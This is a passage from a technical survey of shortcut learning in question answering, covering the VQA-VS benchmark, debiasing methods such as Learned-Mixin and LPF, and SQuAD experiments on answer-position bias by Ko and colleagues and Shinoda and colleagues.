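Here f(w) is the number of questions containing the word, f(a) the number with that answer, f(w, a) the number with both, and K the total number of questions. The denominator, f(w) × f(a) / K, is how often the word and answer would occur together by chance. The highest-scoring word becomes the keyword, and the two highest-scoring words form the keyword pair. The same formula scores objects, using 81 object types from the image annotations instead of words.

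Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 questions have the answer "yellow", 500 contain "banana" and 300 have both. We would expect 10 questions to have both by chance, so the score of "banana" is log 30 ≈ 3.4. If "large" occurs in 5,000 questions, 150 of them with the answer "yellow", its score is log 1.5 ≈ 0.4. The keyword of "What color is the large banana?" is therefore "banana" when the answer is "yellow".

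This formula gives very rare words high scores. A word that occurs only once, in a question with the answer "yellow", scores log 50 and would displace "banana". The training set has 16,932 different keywords, with an average of about 27 questions per keyword.

The choice also depends on the correct answer, which can keep useful questions out of the test set. For example, the question "What color is the bowl behind the banana?" has the answer "white". A model that associates bananas with yellow may get this wrong, so the question is an anti-shortcut example for "banana". But "white" probably has a stronger association with "bowl", so the question joins the "bowl" group. If "white" is a common answer in that group, the question will be missing from the keyword test set.

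### From groups to test sets

VQA-VS uses the same merged pool as VQA-CP v2 but divides the questions at random into 461,124 for training, 32,723 for validation and 164,264 for the in-domain test. Because the photographs have more than five questions each on average, almost every test photograph also appears in the training data.

For each shortcut, the designers grouped the in-domain test questions by their elements and picked out the rare answers using the GQA-OOD rules, with the same limits of 0.9 for entropy and 1.2 times the average for frequency.

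Suppose that 100 test questions have the keyword "vase":

| Answer | Questions | In the keyword OOD set? |
|---|---|---|
| flowers | 45 | no |
| glass | 25 | no |
| white | 12 | yes |
| blue | 9 | yes |
| 2 | 6 | yes |
| table | 3 | yes |

The entropy is 1.451, or 0.81 after dividing by log 6, so the group stays. The answers average 16.7 questions each, which sets the limit at 20. The last four answers fall below the limit, so their 30 questions go into the keyword OOD set.

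The same question can have a rare answer under one shortcut and a common one under another. "What color is the vase?" with the answer "white" goes into the keyword set but not the question-type set, because "white" is one of the most common answers to "what color" questions. If all the "white" and "blue" answers come from "what color" questions, the group for "what color" and "vase" has 12 of one and 9 of the other. Its normalised entropy is 0.99, so the group drops out.

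In the real data, too, the designers dropped many small groups. They kept 52 of the 65 question types in the test data but only 2,137 of the 61,737 keyword pairs.

Every OOD set is a subset of the in-domain test, so researchers can run a trained model once on its 164,264 questions and compute all ten scores. The *VQA-VS* code repository includes a warning against using its standard scripts for models that generate free text, because the scripts mark any answer absent from the training data as wrong.

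### Standard models lose accuracy on every set

The designers trained four models without debiasing and picked the stopping point on the in-domain validation set. The scores are averages over four seeds.

| Test set | Questions | SMRL | UpDn | BAN | LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 164,264 | 62.03 | 65.20 | 66.32 | 72.21 |
| Question type | 23,816 | 27.33 | 32.43 | 33.75 | 36.46 |
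| Keyword | 27,730 | 39.80 | 45.10 | 46.64 | 51.95 |
| Two keywords | 14,358 | 53.03 | 56.06 | 58.36 | 64.17 |
| Type and keyword | 17,630 | 51.96 | 55.29 | 57.11 | 63.22 |
| Object | 38,423 | 27.74 | 33.39 | 34.56 | 37.69 |
| Two objects | 42,806 | 35.55 | 41.31 | 42.45 | 46.40 |
| Type and object | 27,484 | 42.17 | 46.45 | 47.92 | 53.54 |
| Keyword and object | 17,447 | 50.79 | 54.29 | 56.26 | 62.46 |
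| Type, keyword and object | 9,249 | 55.47 | 56.92 | 59.77 | 67.44 |
| Mean of the nine OOD sets | | 42.65 | 46.80 | 48.53 | 53.70 |

The designers conclude that the models learned all nine shortcuts. They also found that models score lower on the sets for which the training answers are more unbalanced. Reliance on these shortcuts would produce that pattern, but the low scores on the question-type and object sets may have a simpler explanation. An object group includes every kind of question asked about images that contain a particular object, such as a chair. "Yes" and "no" will usually be its most common answers, so its rare answers come mostly from open questions, and many of them are rare in the whole dataset. UpDn averages about 53% on open questions, so losing the yes/no questions could explain roughly 12 of the 32 points it loses on the object set.

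LXMERT has the highest score on every set, which the designers credit to the better representations of images and text it learned in pretraining. However, its in-domain score is 18.5 points above its OOD mean, almost the same gap as UpDn's 18.4. LXMERT is better than UpDn at both common and rare answers, but there is no sign that it depends less on the common ones.

### Gains on VQA-CP rarely carry over

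The designers added four debiasing methods to UpDn. The first is Learned-Mixin+H. The second and third are variants of it that replace the answer frequencies of each question type with the predictions of a question-only model or an image-only model. The fourth, SSL, is a self-supervised method that trains on mismatched image-question pairs, much like the random-image regularizer. The table gives each method's change from plain UpDn in percentage points.

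| Test set | Learned-Mixin+H | Question-only variant | Image-only variant | SSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP v2 | +10.44 | +5.55 | −0.88 | +16.02 |
| VQA-VS in-domain | −8.31 | −1.19 | −0.53 | −0.39 |
| Question type | +0.93 | −1.01 | −0.66 | −1.02 |
| Keyword | −1.13 | +0.13 | −0.75 | −1.13 |
| Two keywords | −1.30 | +0.51 | −0.44 | −1.32 |
| Type and keyword | −2.06 | +0.81 | −0.33 | −1.48 |
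| Object | +0.33 | −1.20 | −0.27 | −0.94 |
| Two objects | +0.08 | −1.35 | −0.57 | −0.90 |
| Type and object | −0.30 | −1.08 | −0.28 | −0.92 |
| Keyword and object | −3.15 | +0.10 | −0.49 | −1.40 |
| Type, keyword and object | −1.95 | +0.45 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| Mean of the nine OOD sets | −0.95 | −0.29 | −0.42 | −1.18 |

No method improves the mean. Learned-Mixin+H gains a little on the question-type set and loses on every set that involves keywords. The question-only variant does the reverse. Even the image-only variant does worse on both image-based sets. All the gains are below one point, and the comparison doesn't measure variation between seeds.

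The question-type row is the most informative because VQA-CP targets the same shortcut. Learned-Mixin+H gains 10.4 points on VQA-CP but 0.9 here, and SSL's 16-point gain becomes a one-point loss. As on GQA-OOD, the methods fail even on the shortcut they were designed to address, apparently because reversing the prior no longer helps.

LPF (language-prior feedback) makes this easier to see. It multiplies the loss on each training example by (1 − α)^γ, where α is the bias model's probability for the correct answer. Suppose that 80 of 100 training answers are "yes" and 20 are "no", and that the bias model's probabilities match these frequencies. With γ = 1, each "yes" example has a weight of 0.2 and each "no" example 0.8, so each answer has a total weight of 16. With γ = 5, the total weight of "no" is 256 times that of "yes", which reverses the prior.

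| Model | VQA-CP v2 | VQA-VS in-domain | VQA-VS OOD mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 41.57 | 65.20 | 46.80 |
| with LPF, γ = 1 | 52.07 | 62.73 | 45.03 |
| with LPF, γ = 5 | 55.67 | 54.72 | 43.31 |

A researcher who tuned γ on VQA-CP would choose 5, which is the worse setting on both VQA-VS measures. Adding RUBi to the SMRL base model produces the same conflict, with a gain of 10.9 points on VQA-CP and a loss of 3.9 on the OOD mean.

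The designers recommend measuring robustness by the difference between in-domain and OOD accuracy, with a smaller gap being better. Learned-Mixin+H has a gap of 11.0 points and UpDn has one of 18.4, so Learned-Mixin+H looks much better, although it is less accurate both in-domain and OOD. The gap measure in GQA-OOD has the same weakness.

A stronger base model changes the picture only slightly. Si, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Compressing and Debiasing Vision-Language Pre-Trained Models for Visual Question Answering*, trained LXMERT with the same methods:

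| Training of LXMERT | VQA-CP v2 | VQA-VS in-domain | VQA-VS OOD mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.01 | 72.24 | 53.92 |
| LPF | 62.68 | 68.48 | 50.83 |
| Learned-Mixin+H | 63.55 | 70.22 | 54.41 |

Learned-Mixin+H raises the score on VQA-CP by 15.5 points and the OOD mean by half a point, but lowers the in-domain score by two points. Also removing a tenth of the model's weights gave the best result, raising the OOD mean to 54.75% and bringing the in-domain score back up to 71.97%.

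OAM-VQA, a method that adds descriptions of objects' attributes to LXMERT, makes no deliberate use of the reversed answers in VQA-CP. *Object Attribute Matters in Visual Question Answering* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2024) reports a gain of 9.12 points on VQA-CP v2 and describes it as genuine OOD robustness. On VQA-VS the gain is 0.55 points, from 53.16% to 53.71%. That is smaller than the difference between published scores for plain LXMERT, which reached 53.70% in experiments by the benchmark's designers. The breakdown by question type on VQA-CP could have served as a warning, since OAM-VQA gained 15.6 points on yes/no questions and 26.2 on number questions but only 0.4 on the rest.

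Some researchers keep the information that debiasing methods try to remove. *Jointly Modeling Inter- & Intra-Modality Dependencies for Multi-modal Learning* (Madaan, Makino and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the predictions of a question-only model, an image-only model and a joint model that takes both inputs, and uses all three at test time. The paper reports that this works better than the joint model alone on several datasets, including VQA-VS. This is consistent with the GQA-OOD experiment in which RUBi needed its question-only branch at test time to match UpDn.

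### How the validation set changes the result

The designers also measured how much a researcher gains by choosing the stopping point on shifted data. They saved each model after every epoch and selected the checkpoint that scored highest on the OOD test sets, on shifted validation sets built the same way, or on the in-domain validation set. The table gives the mean accuracy on the OOD test sets for each selection method.

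| Model | Selected on OOD test | Selected on shifted validation | Selected on in-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 47.08 | 46.96 | 46.80 |
| UpDn with SSL | 47.32 | 47.22 | 45.62 |
| LXMERT | 53.97 | 53.88 | 53.88 |

SSL beats UpDn by about a quarter of a point when model selection uses shifted data and loses by 1.2 points when it does not. The scores of UpDn and LXMERT barely change either way. The choice of validation set can decide whether a method appears to help. The designers also attribute SSL's inflated VQA-CP score to selection on the test set, but that can explain only a small part of its 16-point gain, because the same practice adds only 1.7 points on VQA-VS.

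The VQA-VS paper argues for selecting models on in-domain validation data because developers do not know in advance how the data will shift. This is a strict test for debiasing methods, since a model may still rely heavily on the bias at the epoch with the best in-domain score. GQA-OOD's shifted validation set suits developers who know the bias and have some examples that contradict it.

### Hand-picked shortcuts and overlapping sets

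The nine OOD sets must share questions, because their sizes add up to 218,943 and the in-domain test has only 164,264. The largest overlap the designers mention is between the question-type and object sets, which share about 18,800 questions (79% of the question-type set and 49% of the object set). Learned-Mixin+H's gains on these two sets may therefore come largely from the same questions. The mean over the nine sets also counts many questions several times.

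The designers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the shortcuts from one another and that the image annotations are too coarse. They also say that their automatic selection of keywords and objects makes more errors than human annotators would, but they do not measure how many. With only 81 kinds of object, VQA-VS has no test for shortcuts based on an object's colour, its position or the general scene.

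The designers still choose the shortcuts. Mining, as in VQA-CounterExamples, can find combinations that nobody thought of, but only among the words and objects it receives as input. *Causal Debiasing for Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) again relies on hand-picked features in VCR-OOD, a later dataset for questions that require common sense. One test groups questions by their verbs and has only 1,045 examples, and the other groups images by their objects and has only 1,687.

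## SQuAD with every training answer in the first sentence

GQA-OOD and VQA-VS keep a natural training set and pick out unusual test questions. For reading comprehension, Ko and colleagues instead trained models only on the SQuAD training examples whose answer is in the first sentence of the passage, then tested them on the ordinary development set. They used an automatic sentence splitter to find the sentence boundaries, and 28,263 of the 87,599 training examples qualified.

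The development set has 10,570 questions. The 3,637 with answers in the first sentence serve as an in-domain test, and the other 6,933 serve as an OOD test of the same trained model. The shift is in the position of the answers rather than their content. A model can exploit the training data by learning that words after the first sentence never contain the answer.

### The drop and the equal-size control

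Ko and colleagues tested BiDAF, an older recurrent network, and BERT and XLNet, two Transformers pretrained on large amounts of text. BERT receives each word's absolute position in the input, while XLNet encodes the distances between words. The table gives F1 on the full development set.

| Training data | Examples | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training set | 87,599 | 76.46 | 88.63 | 89.24 |
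| Random sample | 28,263 | 70.52 | 85.06 | 88.32 |
| Answers in first sentence only | 28,263 | 27.92 | 37.48 | 45.27 |
| Same examples, passages cut to the first sentence | 28,263 | 63.21 | 81.18 | 82.84 |
| Same examples, sentences shuffled | 28,263 | 65.20 | 81.90 | 86.18 |

The biased set has less than a third of the original examples, so a model trained on it would lose some accuracy even without the bias. The random sample controls for this loss. BERT loses 3.6 points from training on fewer examples and another 47.6 when all the answers are in the first sentence, a total of about 51 points. The correction matters more for BiDAF, which loses 5.9 points from the smaller sample alone.

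The comparison also avoids a problem with GQA-OOD and VQA-CounterExamples, whose selected test questions may be harder. Here every model answers the same questions, so difficult wording or wrong labels would lower all the scores. Questions answered after the first sentence also aren't harder for BERT, which scores 88.61% on them and 88.68% on the rest when trained on the full set.

After training on the biased set, BERT scores 85.81% on first-sentence questions and 12.12% on the rest. The overall score is the weighted mean of the two:

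(3,637 × 85.81 + 6,933 × 12.12) / 10,570 ≈ 37.48

BERT therefore answers first-sentence questions almost as well as it does after full training, and nearly all the drop in performance is on the other questions. Even the 12.12% may overstate how well it finds answers in later sentences, because the metric compares words, not positions, so a model can earn credit if the right name or date also occurs in the first sentence.

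BiDAF shows the same pattern, with 72.91% on first-sentence questions and 4.34% on the rest. XLNet's published scores on these two subsets are 87.24% and 16.77%, which would give an overall score of about 41.0%. The paper reports 45.27%, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong. The overall score drops by more than 40 points whichever overall figure is used.

### Why cutting or shuffling the passages helps

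The biased set might differ from the random sample in more than answer position. The first sentence of a Wikipedia paragraph often introduces the topic, so questions about it may be of a different kind. The shuffling experiment controls for this by keeping the same questions, answers and sentences but reordering the sentences, so the answers are no longer all at the start. BERT's score rises to 81.90%, only 3.2 points below its score with the random sample. Differences in the questions or the disrupted text, in which a pronoun may come before the name it refers to, could each explain some of that gap.

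More surprisingly, cutting each training passage to its first sentence works almost as well. BERT never sees a later sentence during this training, yet it scores 81.18% on complete passages. Ko and colleagues conclude that the position of an answer matters relative to the length of the input. The result also suggests that the biased model fails because it learns to avoid later sentences, not because it lacks practice with them. When the training passages are complete, every example penalises the model for giving probability to words outside the first sentence, and cutting the passages removes those words.

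Measurements inside BERT also suggest a bias toward the start of the passage. Ko and colleagues compared each word's initial vector with its vector in the last layer, treating high similarity as a sign that the network had preserved information about the word. In the biased model, similarity was high for the first few words and then fell. Its output scores also correlated more strongly with this similarity than those of a model trained on the full data did, especially in the last few layers.

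Ko and colleagues do not consider either change to the passages a general remedy. Finer biases, such as in a word's position within its sentence, could cause the same problem again. A model also cannot learn to combine information from several sentences if training removes or scrambles them.

### Other sentences and other datasets

Ko and colleagues also built similar training sets for answers in later sentences, and their *position bias* code repository provides all five sets. The table gives each set's size, its share of the SQuAD training data, and F1 on the full development set.

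| Sentence with the answer | Examples | Share | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 28,263 | 32.3% | 27.92 | 37.48 | 45.27 |
| Second | 20,593 | 23.5% | 25.74 | 43.14 | 55.01 |
| Third | 15,567 | 17.8% | 19.04 | 52.89 | 54.56 |
| Fourth | 10,379 | 11.8% | 16.50 | 58.01 | 58.74 |
| Fifth or later | 12,610 | 14.4% | 19.65 | 66.69 | 66.67 |

BERT does better when trained on the later subsets, even though they are smaller. The first sentence always starts at the first word, but the fourth might start at word 60 in one passage and word 110 in another. Answers in later sentences are therefore spread over more positions, especially in the last subset, which covers several sentences, and this makes the bias harder to learn. BiDAF does not improve in the same way, perhaps because smaller training sets hurt its accuracy more. The later subsets have no random samples of matching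 size, so we can't separate the effect of answer position from that of training set size.

The other two datasets are NewsQA, which has questions about CNN articles, and Natural Questions, which has queries and passages from Google searches. For each, Ko and colleagues made one training set with answers in the first sentence and another with answers in later sentences. Each set has 17,000 examples for NewsQA and 40,000 for Natural Questions. The table gives BERT's F1 on the ordinary development sets.

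| Training answers | NewsQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 69.94 | 78.79 |
| First sentence only | 27.99 | 56.79 |
| Later sentences only | 56.15 | 49.59 |

Some of each drop must come from the smaller training sets, and again there is no random sample for measuring how much. But the two biased sets for each dataset are the same size, so we can compare them with each other. On NewsQA, training on first-sentence answers lowers performance far more than training on later answers. On Natural Questions, training on later answers lowers it somewhat more, as one would expect if many of the development answers are in the first sentence.

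### Debiasing with a position prior

Ko and colleagues then tried to keep a model trained on the biased set from learning the bias. Their main method was bias ensembling, with one of two tables of answer frequencies as the bias-only model. The word-level prior gives each word position the share of training answers at that position. The sentence-level prior gives every word in a sentence the share of training answers in that sentence. In the biased set, that share is 1 for the first sentence and 0 for all others.

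They also tried two simpler methods on BERT. Randomised positions replace the usual position numbers with 384 numbers drawn at random from 1 to 512 and sorted, so the words keep their order but their exact positions vary. Entropy regularisation encourages BERT to preserve the same amount of information about each word throughout the passage.

| BERT trained on the biased set | First-sentence questions | Other questions | All |
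|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 85.81 | 12.12 | 37.48 |
| Randomised positions | 80.73 | 34.63 | 50.49 |
| Entropy regularisation | 86.17 | 15.72 | 39.96 |
| Word-level prior, product of experts | 87.08 | 12.88 | 38.41 |
| Word-level prior, Learned-Mixin | 86.56 | 13.43 | 38.59 |
| Sentence-level prior, product of experts | 87.06 | 18.73 | 42.24 |
| Sentence-level prior, Learned-Mixin | 85.15 | 79.79 | 81.64 |

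Only the last combination comes close to the 85.06% that BERT reached with the random sample. It lowers F1 on first-sentence questions by less than one point and raises it on the other questions by almost 68. The same combination raises BiDAF's overall score from 27.92% to 62.84% and XLNet's from 45.27% to 79.16%, although both models lose five or six points on first-sentence questions.

It also helps on the other subsets, though less the later the training answers appear. BERT reaches 80.36% when the training answers are all in the second sentence and 72.30% when they are in the fifth or later. With first-sentence training, the score on NewsQA rises from 27.99% to 44.50%, which is only a partial recovery, and the score on Natural Questions rises from 56.79% to 72.83%.

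### A possible reason why the plain product fails

With BERT, the product of experts scores 42.24% and Learned-Mixin scores 81.64%, although both use the same sentence-level prior. The published equations may explain the gap. Both formulas use log b as the bias term, and for the biased set the paper sets log b, rather than b, to 1 inside the first sentence and 0 outside it.

The plain version therefore multiplies the probability of each first-sentence word by e¹ ≈ 2.7 before rescaling. In Learned-Mixin, the learned coefficient g averaged 7.42 during BERT's training, which makes the factor e^7.42 ≈ 1,670. If b were the actual frequency, its logarithm would be 0 inside the first sentence and minus infinity outside, so even the plain version would give every word outside the first sentence a probability of zero.

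Suppose a passage has five sentences and the main model starts by giving each a probability of 0.2. As in the tennis example, the push towards the first sentence is one minus its combined probability. The last column of the table gives the probability the main model must assign to the first sentence for the combined probability to reach 99%.

| Factor for first-sentence words | Combined probability at the start | Push towards the first sentence | Needed from the main model |
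|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias model) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 99% |
| 2.7 (product of experts) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 97% |
| 1,670 (Learned-Mixin) | 0.998 | 0.002 | 6% |

With a factor of 2.7, the main model still has to learn a strong preference for the first sentence to fit the training data. The bias term supplies that preference when the factor is 1,670, so learning it in the main model as well would barely improve the fit.

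The same arithmetic could explain why the word-level prior fails. If 5% of training answers start at a given position, the plain product multiplies that position's probability by only e^0.05 ≈ 1.05. Even a coefficient of 7.42 would raise the factor to only about 1.45.

This calculation uses the printed equations, and it describes the actual experiments only if the code also uses frequencies rather than their logarithms. The instructions in the *position bias* repository load the same statistics file for both methods, which is consistent with the difference lying in the coefficient. The calculation does not explain why the plain product helped XLNet much more than BERT, raising XLNet's score on questions about later sentences from 16.77% to 39.93%. When the training answers were in the fifth sentence or later, the plain product raised XLNet's overall score from 66.67% to 81.85%, almost as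 high as Learned-Mixin's 82.79%.

If the explanation is right, Learned-Mixin's success depends little on its ability to adjust the weight for each example. A product of experts with a fixed coefficient of about 7 might do as well, but Ko and colleagues do not report testing one.

Bias ensembling usually needs training examples on which the bias gives the wrong answer. This set has none, but the method still works because the prior only identifies the sentence that contains the answer. To reduce the loss further, the main model must learn to match the question to a phrase within that sentence, and this skill carries over to other sentences. In VQA-CP, the bias model predicts the answer itself, so a perfectly reliable bias would leave the main model with nothing to learn.

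### Does the bias model contain the solution?

The 81.64% depends on knowing the bias in advance. The designers built the training set by selecting answers in the first sentence, and the bias model that achieved this score marks the first sentence. The word-level prior, which uses the same training data but ignores sentence boundaries, barely improves the score. A developer facing an unknown bias would not know which unit to count. In *Look to the Right*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) make a similar criticism of their own hand-written priors for another kind of position bias, calling them inflexible because they are specific to one training distribution.

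One defence of the method is that its prior requires no information about the test set. The general formula computes the prior from the number of training answers in each sentence position, and all of them are in the first. The test set also doesn't reverse the training bias, so a model that avoided the first sentence would fail on about a third of the development questions, whereas in VQA-CP reversing the prior raises the score. BERT with Learned-Mixin does well both on these questions and on the rest, so it cannot have gained by reversing the bias.

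Ko and colleagues also point out that their method keeps its accuracy when the training data are not biased in this way. On the full training set, BERT scores 88.63% without debiasing, 88.87% with the product of experts and 88.44% with Learned-Mixin. This is useful but weak evidence, because ordinary BERT already scored the same on both parts of the development set, so there was little bias to remove. The prior is also much flatter, so by the printed equation the plain product favours words in the first sentence over words in the second by a factor of only e^(0.323 − 0.235) ≈ 1.09.

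The reply therefore answers the charge of exploiting the test set, but not the charge of knowing the bias in advance. The experiment shows that a model trained only on first-sentence answers can learn to read the whole passage if the designer specifies the right feature, but not that the method would find that feature.

The result is less impressive when compared with shuffling the sentences in the passages. Shuffling requires only the suspicion that sentence order matters, and it does slightly better than Learned-Mixin with BERT (81.90% against 81.64%) and clearly better with BiDAF (65.20% against 62.84%) and XLNet (86.18% against 79.16%). Shuffling suits SQuAD because most of its questions can be answered from a single sentence. Learned-Mixin leaves the passages intact, which would matter more for questions that require several sentences.

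### How skewed are answer positions in ordinary datasets?

Nobody would collect a training set with every answer in the first sentence, and SQuAD is far from this extreme, with about a third of its answers there. Some of this imbalance arises because short passages have no fourth or fifth sentence. Answers are spread more evenly when position is measured in characters. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) reports that, of 92,749 answers to the answerable questions in version 2 of SQuAD, 21,220 start within the first 100 characters and 20,384 start after the first 500.

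Some other datasets are more skewed than SQuAD. Hofstätter, Lipani and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking*, found that answers in MS MARCO, a large dataset of search questions, are heavily concentrated near the beginning of the passage, while those in SQuAD 2.0 are spread almost evenly. They suggest that the difference comes from how the data were collected. SQuAD's annotators wrote questions about a given passage, but MS MARCO's annotators judged ten candidate passages for each question and may have favoured those with an early answer. *Where is the answer?* (2024) reports a skew towards the beginning in questions about Wikipedia articles on films.

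Hofstätter and colleagues measured the effect on models that rank passages by relevance to a question. They cut each test passage at a random word and swapped the two parts, which spreads the answers evenly. On a measure that rewards placing relevant passages near the top of the list, a BERT model trained on the original MS MARCO data scored 0.432 on the original test set and 0.395 on the altered one. When trained on altered passages, the model scored 0.416 and 0.415. The biased model looked better on the original test set but did worse when the answers could be anywhere in the passage. On SQuAD, the scores hardly changed.

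Testing on a different dataset may not expose the problem, because that dataset may have the same skew. In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on different question-answering datasets often rely on the same biases to a comparable degree. They recommend splitting the test data in two by the suspected feature, such as which sentence contains the answer, and comparing a model's scores on the two parts. Differences between human annotators on the same parts indicate how much of the gap comes from question difficulty.

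A mild skew may do little harm if the training data contain enough exceptions. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) varied the share of these exceptions, or anti-shortcut examples, in training sets of 5,000 SQuAD questions. They found the first-sentence shortcut easier to learn than shortcuts based on matching words or answer types, but a smaller share of exceptions was enough to prevent it. Two thirds of SQuAD's training answers lie outside the first sentence, which fits BERT's equal scores on the two parts of the development set. The 48-point loss on the biased set therefore shows what a model can learn from extreme data, not how much models trained on ordinary SQuAD rely on position.

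Yu, Han and Park (2026) applied the same design to document retrieval in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* They trained eight pretrained models on four sets of about 41,000 examples each. In three of the sets, the relevant information was always at the beginning, middle or end of the document, depending on the set. The fourth mixed the three positions evenly. All eight models came to favour the position they had trained on, despite large differences in architecture. The models trained on the mixed set were the least sensitive to position.

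Yu and colleagues also tested the models on three standard retrieval benchmarks. In FEVER and HotpotQA, most of the relevant information is near the beginning, and models trained only on beginnings did better on average than those trained on the mixed set (0.491 against 0.357 on FEVER, and 0.338 against 0.284 on HotpotQA). In SciFact, where the information is more spread out, models trained on the mixed set did better (0.393 against 0.351).

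## SQuAD subsets by relative position and by combinations of shortcuts

The position of the answer sentence is only one of the cues a reading-comprehension model can exploit. In two 2022 studies, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa trained models on SQuAD subsets selected using other cues. *Look to the Right* selects examples by the distance between the answer and the nearest word that also occurs in the question. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* selects examples on which three shortcuts all work, to find out which one a model learns first.

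### Distance from the question's words

In *Look to the Right*, Shinoda and colleagues call a word overlapping if it occurs in both the passage and the question. If the answer runs from word s to word e, an overlapping word at position j has the distance

f(j) = j − s, if j < s

f(j) = 0, if s ≤ j ≤ e

f(j) = j − e, if j > e

The relative position d of the answer is the signed distance from the answer to the nearest overlapping word. It is negative if that word comes before the answer, positive if it comes after, and 0 if the answer itself contains an overlapping word.

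One SQuAD question is "How often is Notre Dame's the Juggler published?", and the passage says "The other magazine, The Juggler, is released twice a year". Counting from 0, the answer "twice" is word 7, so s and e are both 7.

| Overlapping word | Position j | Distance j − 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | −7 |
| The | 3 | −4 |
| Juggler | 4 | −3 |
| is | 5 | −2 |

The nearest overlapping word is "is", so d = −2. Function words count as much as content words. In another example, the answer "1924" follows "in", which also occurs in the question, so d = −1 even though "in" has little to do with the topic.

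The four training subsets contain the SQuAD examples with d ≤ −1 (33,256), |d| = 1 (30,003), d = 0 (21,266) and d ≥ 1 (25,191). The |d| = 1 subset shares examples with the d ≤ −1 and d ≥ 1 subsets. The other three subsets share no examples and total 79,713, 64% of which have an overlapping word inside the answer or right next to it. About 7,900 of SQuAD's 87,599 training examples are in none of the subsets. Shinoda and colleagues exclude examples with a tie, such as an overlapping word on each side of the answer. They describe these as few, but ties probably account for most of the missing examples.

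### Scores on seen and unseen positions

The table gives F1 on the SQuAD development set for BERT after ordinary training on each subset. Bold marks the positions that occur in the training subset.

| Trained on | d ≤ −3 | d = −2 | d = −1 | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 | d ≥ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training set | **82.19** | **90.82** | **90.25** | **86.47** | **92.49** | **90.14** | **81.43** |
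| d ≤ −1 | **78.17** | **88.34** | **88.38** | 67.82 | 71.62 | 77.22 | 69.54 |
| \|d\| = 1 | 65.62 | 77.69 | **88.70** | 69.96 | **90.88** | 80.84 | 66.42 |
| d = 0 | 60.75 | 67.94 | 73.11 | **82.85** | 67.72 | 64.74 | 52.88 |
| d ≥ 1 | 68.03 | 74.63 | 74.08 | 63.21 | **90.28** | **89.44** | **75.42** |

Compared with full training, the models lose between 1 and 6 points on positions in their training data and between 9 and 29 on other positions. For example, the model trained on d ≤ −1, where the answer is always to the right of the nearest overlapping word, loses about 2 points at d = −1 but 19 at d = 0 and 21 at d = 1.

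The baseline is trained on the whole training set, which has up to four times as many examples as a subset, so part of each loss comes from having less data. Unlike the first-sentence split, these subsets are not compared with a random sample of equal size. The small losses on seen positions do not measure this effect properly either, because a subset such as d ≤ −1 keeps every training example at those positions and removes only the others. Still, Ko and colleagues found that cutting SQuAD to a random 28,263 examples lowered BERT's score by only 3.6 points.

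Comparing the subsets gives better evidence that size is not the main cause. At d = 0, the model trained on the smallest subset scores 82.85%, at least 13 points more than the models trained on the other three. At d = 1, the model trained on d ≥ 1 beats the one trained on d ≤ −1 by 19 points, although it was trained on 8,000 fewer examples.

These losses are much smaller than those from training on the first-sentence split, after which BERT scored only 12% on answers in later sentences. One likely reason is that relative position narrows down the answer's location less. The Juggler sentence alone has four overlapping words, and a whole passage has many more, so a model that looks next to such words must still select the right one, whereas a model that has learned to look in the first sentence can ignore most of the passage.

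### A rule and a learned bias model

Shinoda and colleagues then applied the product of experts and Learned-Mixin with two kinds of bias model. The first is a fixed rule for each subset. For |d| = 1, it gives equal probability to every word next to an overlapping word, and for d = 0, to every overlapping word. The second, PosOnly, is a BERT model trained to find answers from a string of ones and zeros that marks which words overlap. For "The other magazine, The Juggler, is released twice", the input is 1 0 0 1 1 1 0 0. Unlike the fixed rule, PosOnly has to learn which relative positions are common in the training subset.

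The next table shows how much Learned-Mixin changes F1 relative to ordinary training, averaged over the unseen columns and over the seen columns of the previous table, with equal weight for each column.

| Trained on | Rule, unseen | Rule, seen | PosOnly, unseen | PosOnly, seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d ≤ −1 | +1.4 | +0.8 | +7.4 | −1.6 |
| \|d\| = 1 | +5.9 | −0.2 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| d = 0 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +2.9 | −1.5 |
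| d ≥ 1 | +2.9 | +0.6 | +5.7 | −3.0 |

PosOnly helps more than the rule on unseen positions in three of the four cases, but it lowers accuracy on seen positions by 1.5 to 3 points. Its largest gain is 11 points, at d = 1 after training on d ≤ −1, though the model still scores 10 points lower than with full training. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that PosOnly generalises better and that the rule preserves more accuracy on seen positions.

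The comparison may understate how well the rule can work, though. If d ≤ −1, the nearest overlapping word comes before the answer, so the rule should favour words that follow an overlapping word. The formula in the paper instead favours words that precede one, and it has the opposite error for d ≥ 1. The results suggest that the experiments had the same error. With the product of experts, the rule lowered F1 at d = 1 from 71.62% to 25.23% after training on d ≤ −1, and at d = −1 from 74.08% to 29.08% after training on d ≥ 1. Those are the positions that the printed formula favours. When a bias model keeps giving high probability to wrong words, the main model learns to lower their probability, and it still does so at test time. Learned-Mixin can limit this effect by reducing the weight of the bias model, which would explain why the rule changed its scores so little in these two cases.

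The |d| = 1 subset avoids this problem because its rule treats both sides alike. On this subset, the rule raises scores on unseen positions more than PosOnly does and barely lowers them on seen positions. At d = 0 the rule barely helps, perhaps because it marks only overlapping words, and the first word of such an answer may not overlap. PosOnly has therefore not been shown to outperform a correct rule on the two one-sided subsets.

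PosOnly also requires less advance knowledge of the bias than the sentence-level prior of Ko and colleagues does. A designer using PosOnly has to suspect that overlapping words matter, but doesn't have to know how far the answers are from those words.

### The distance shortcut in ordinary SQuAD models

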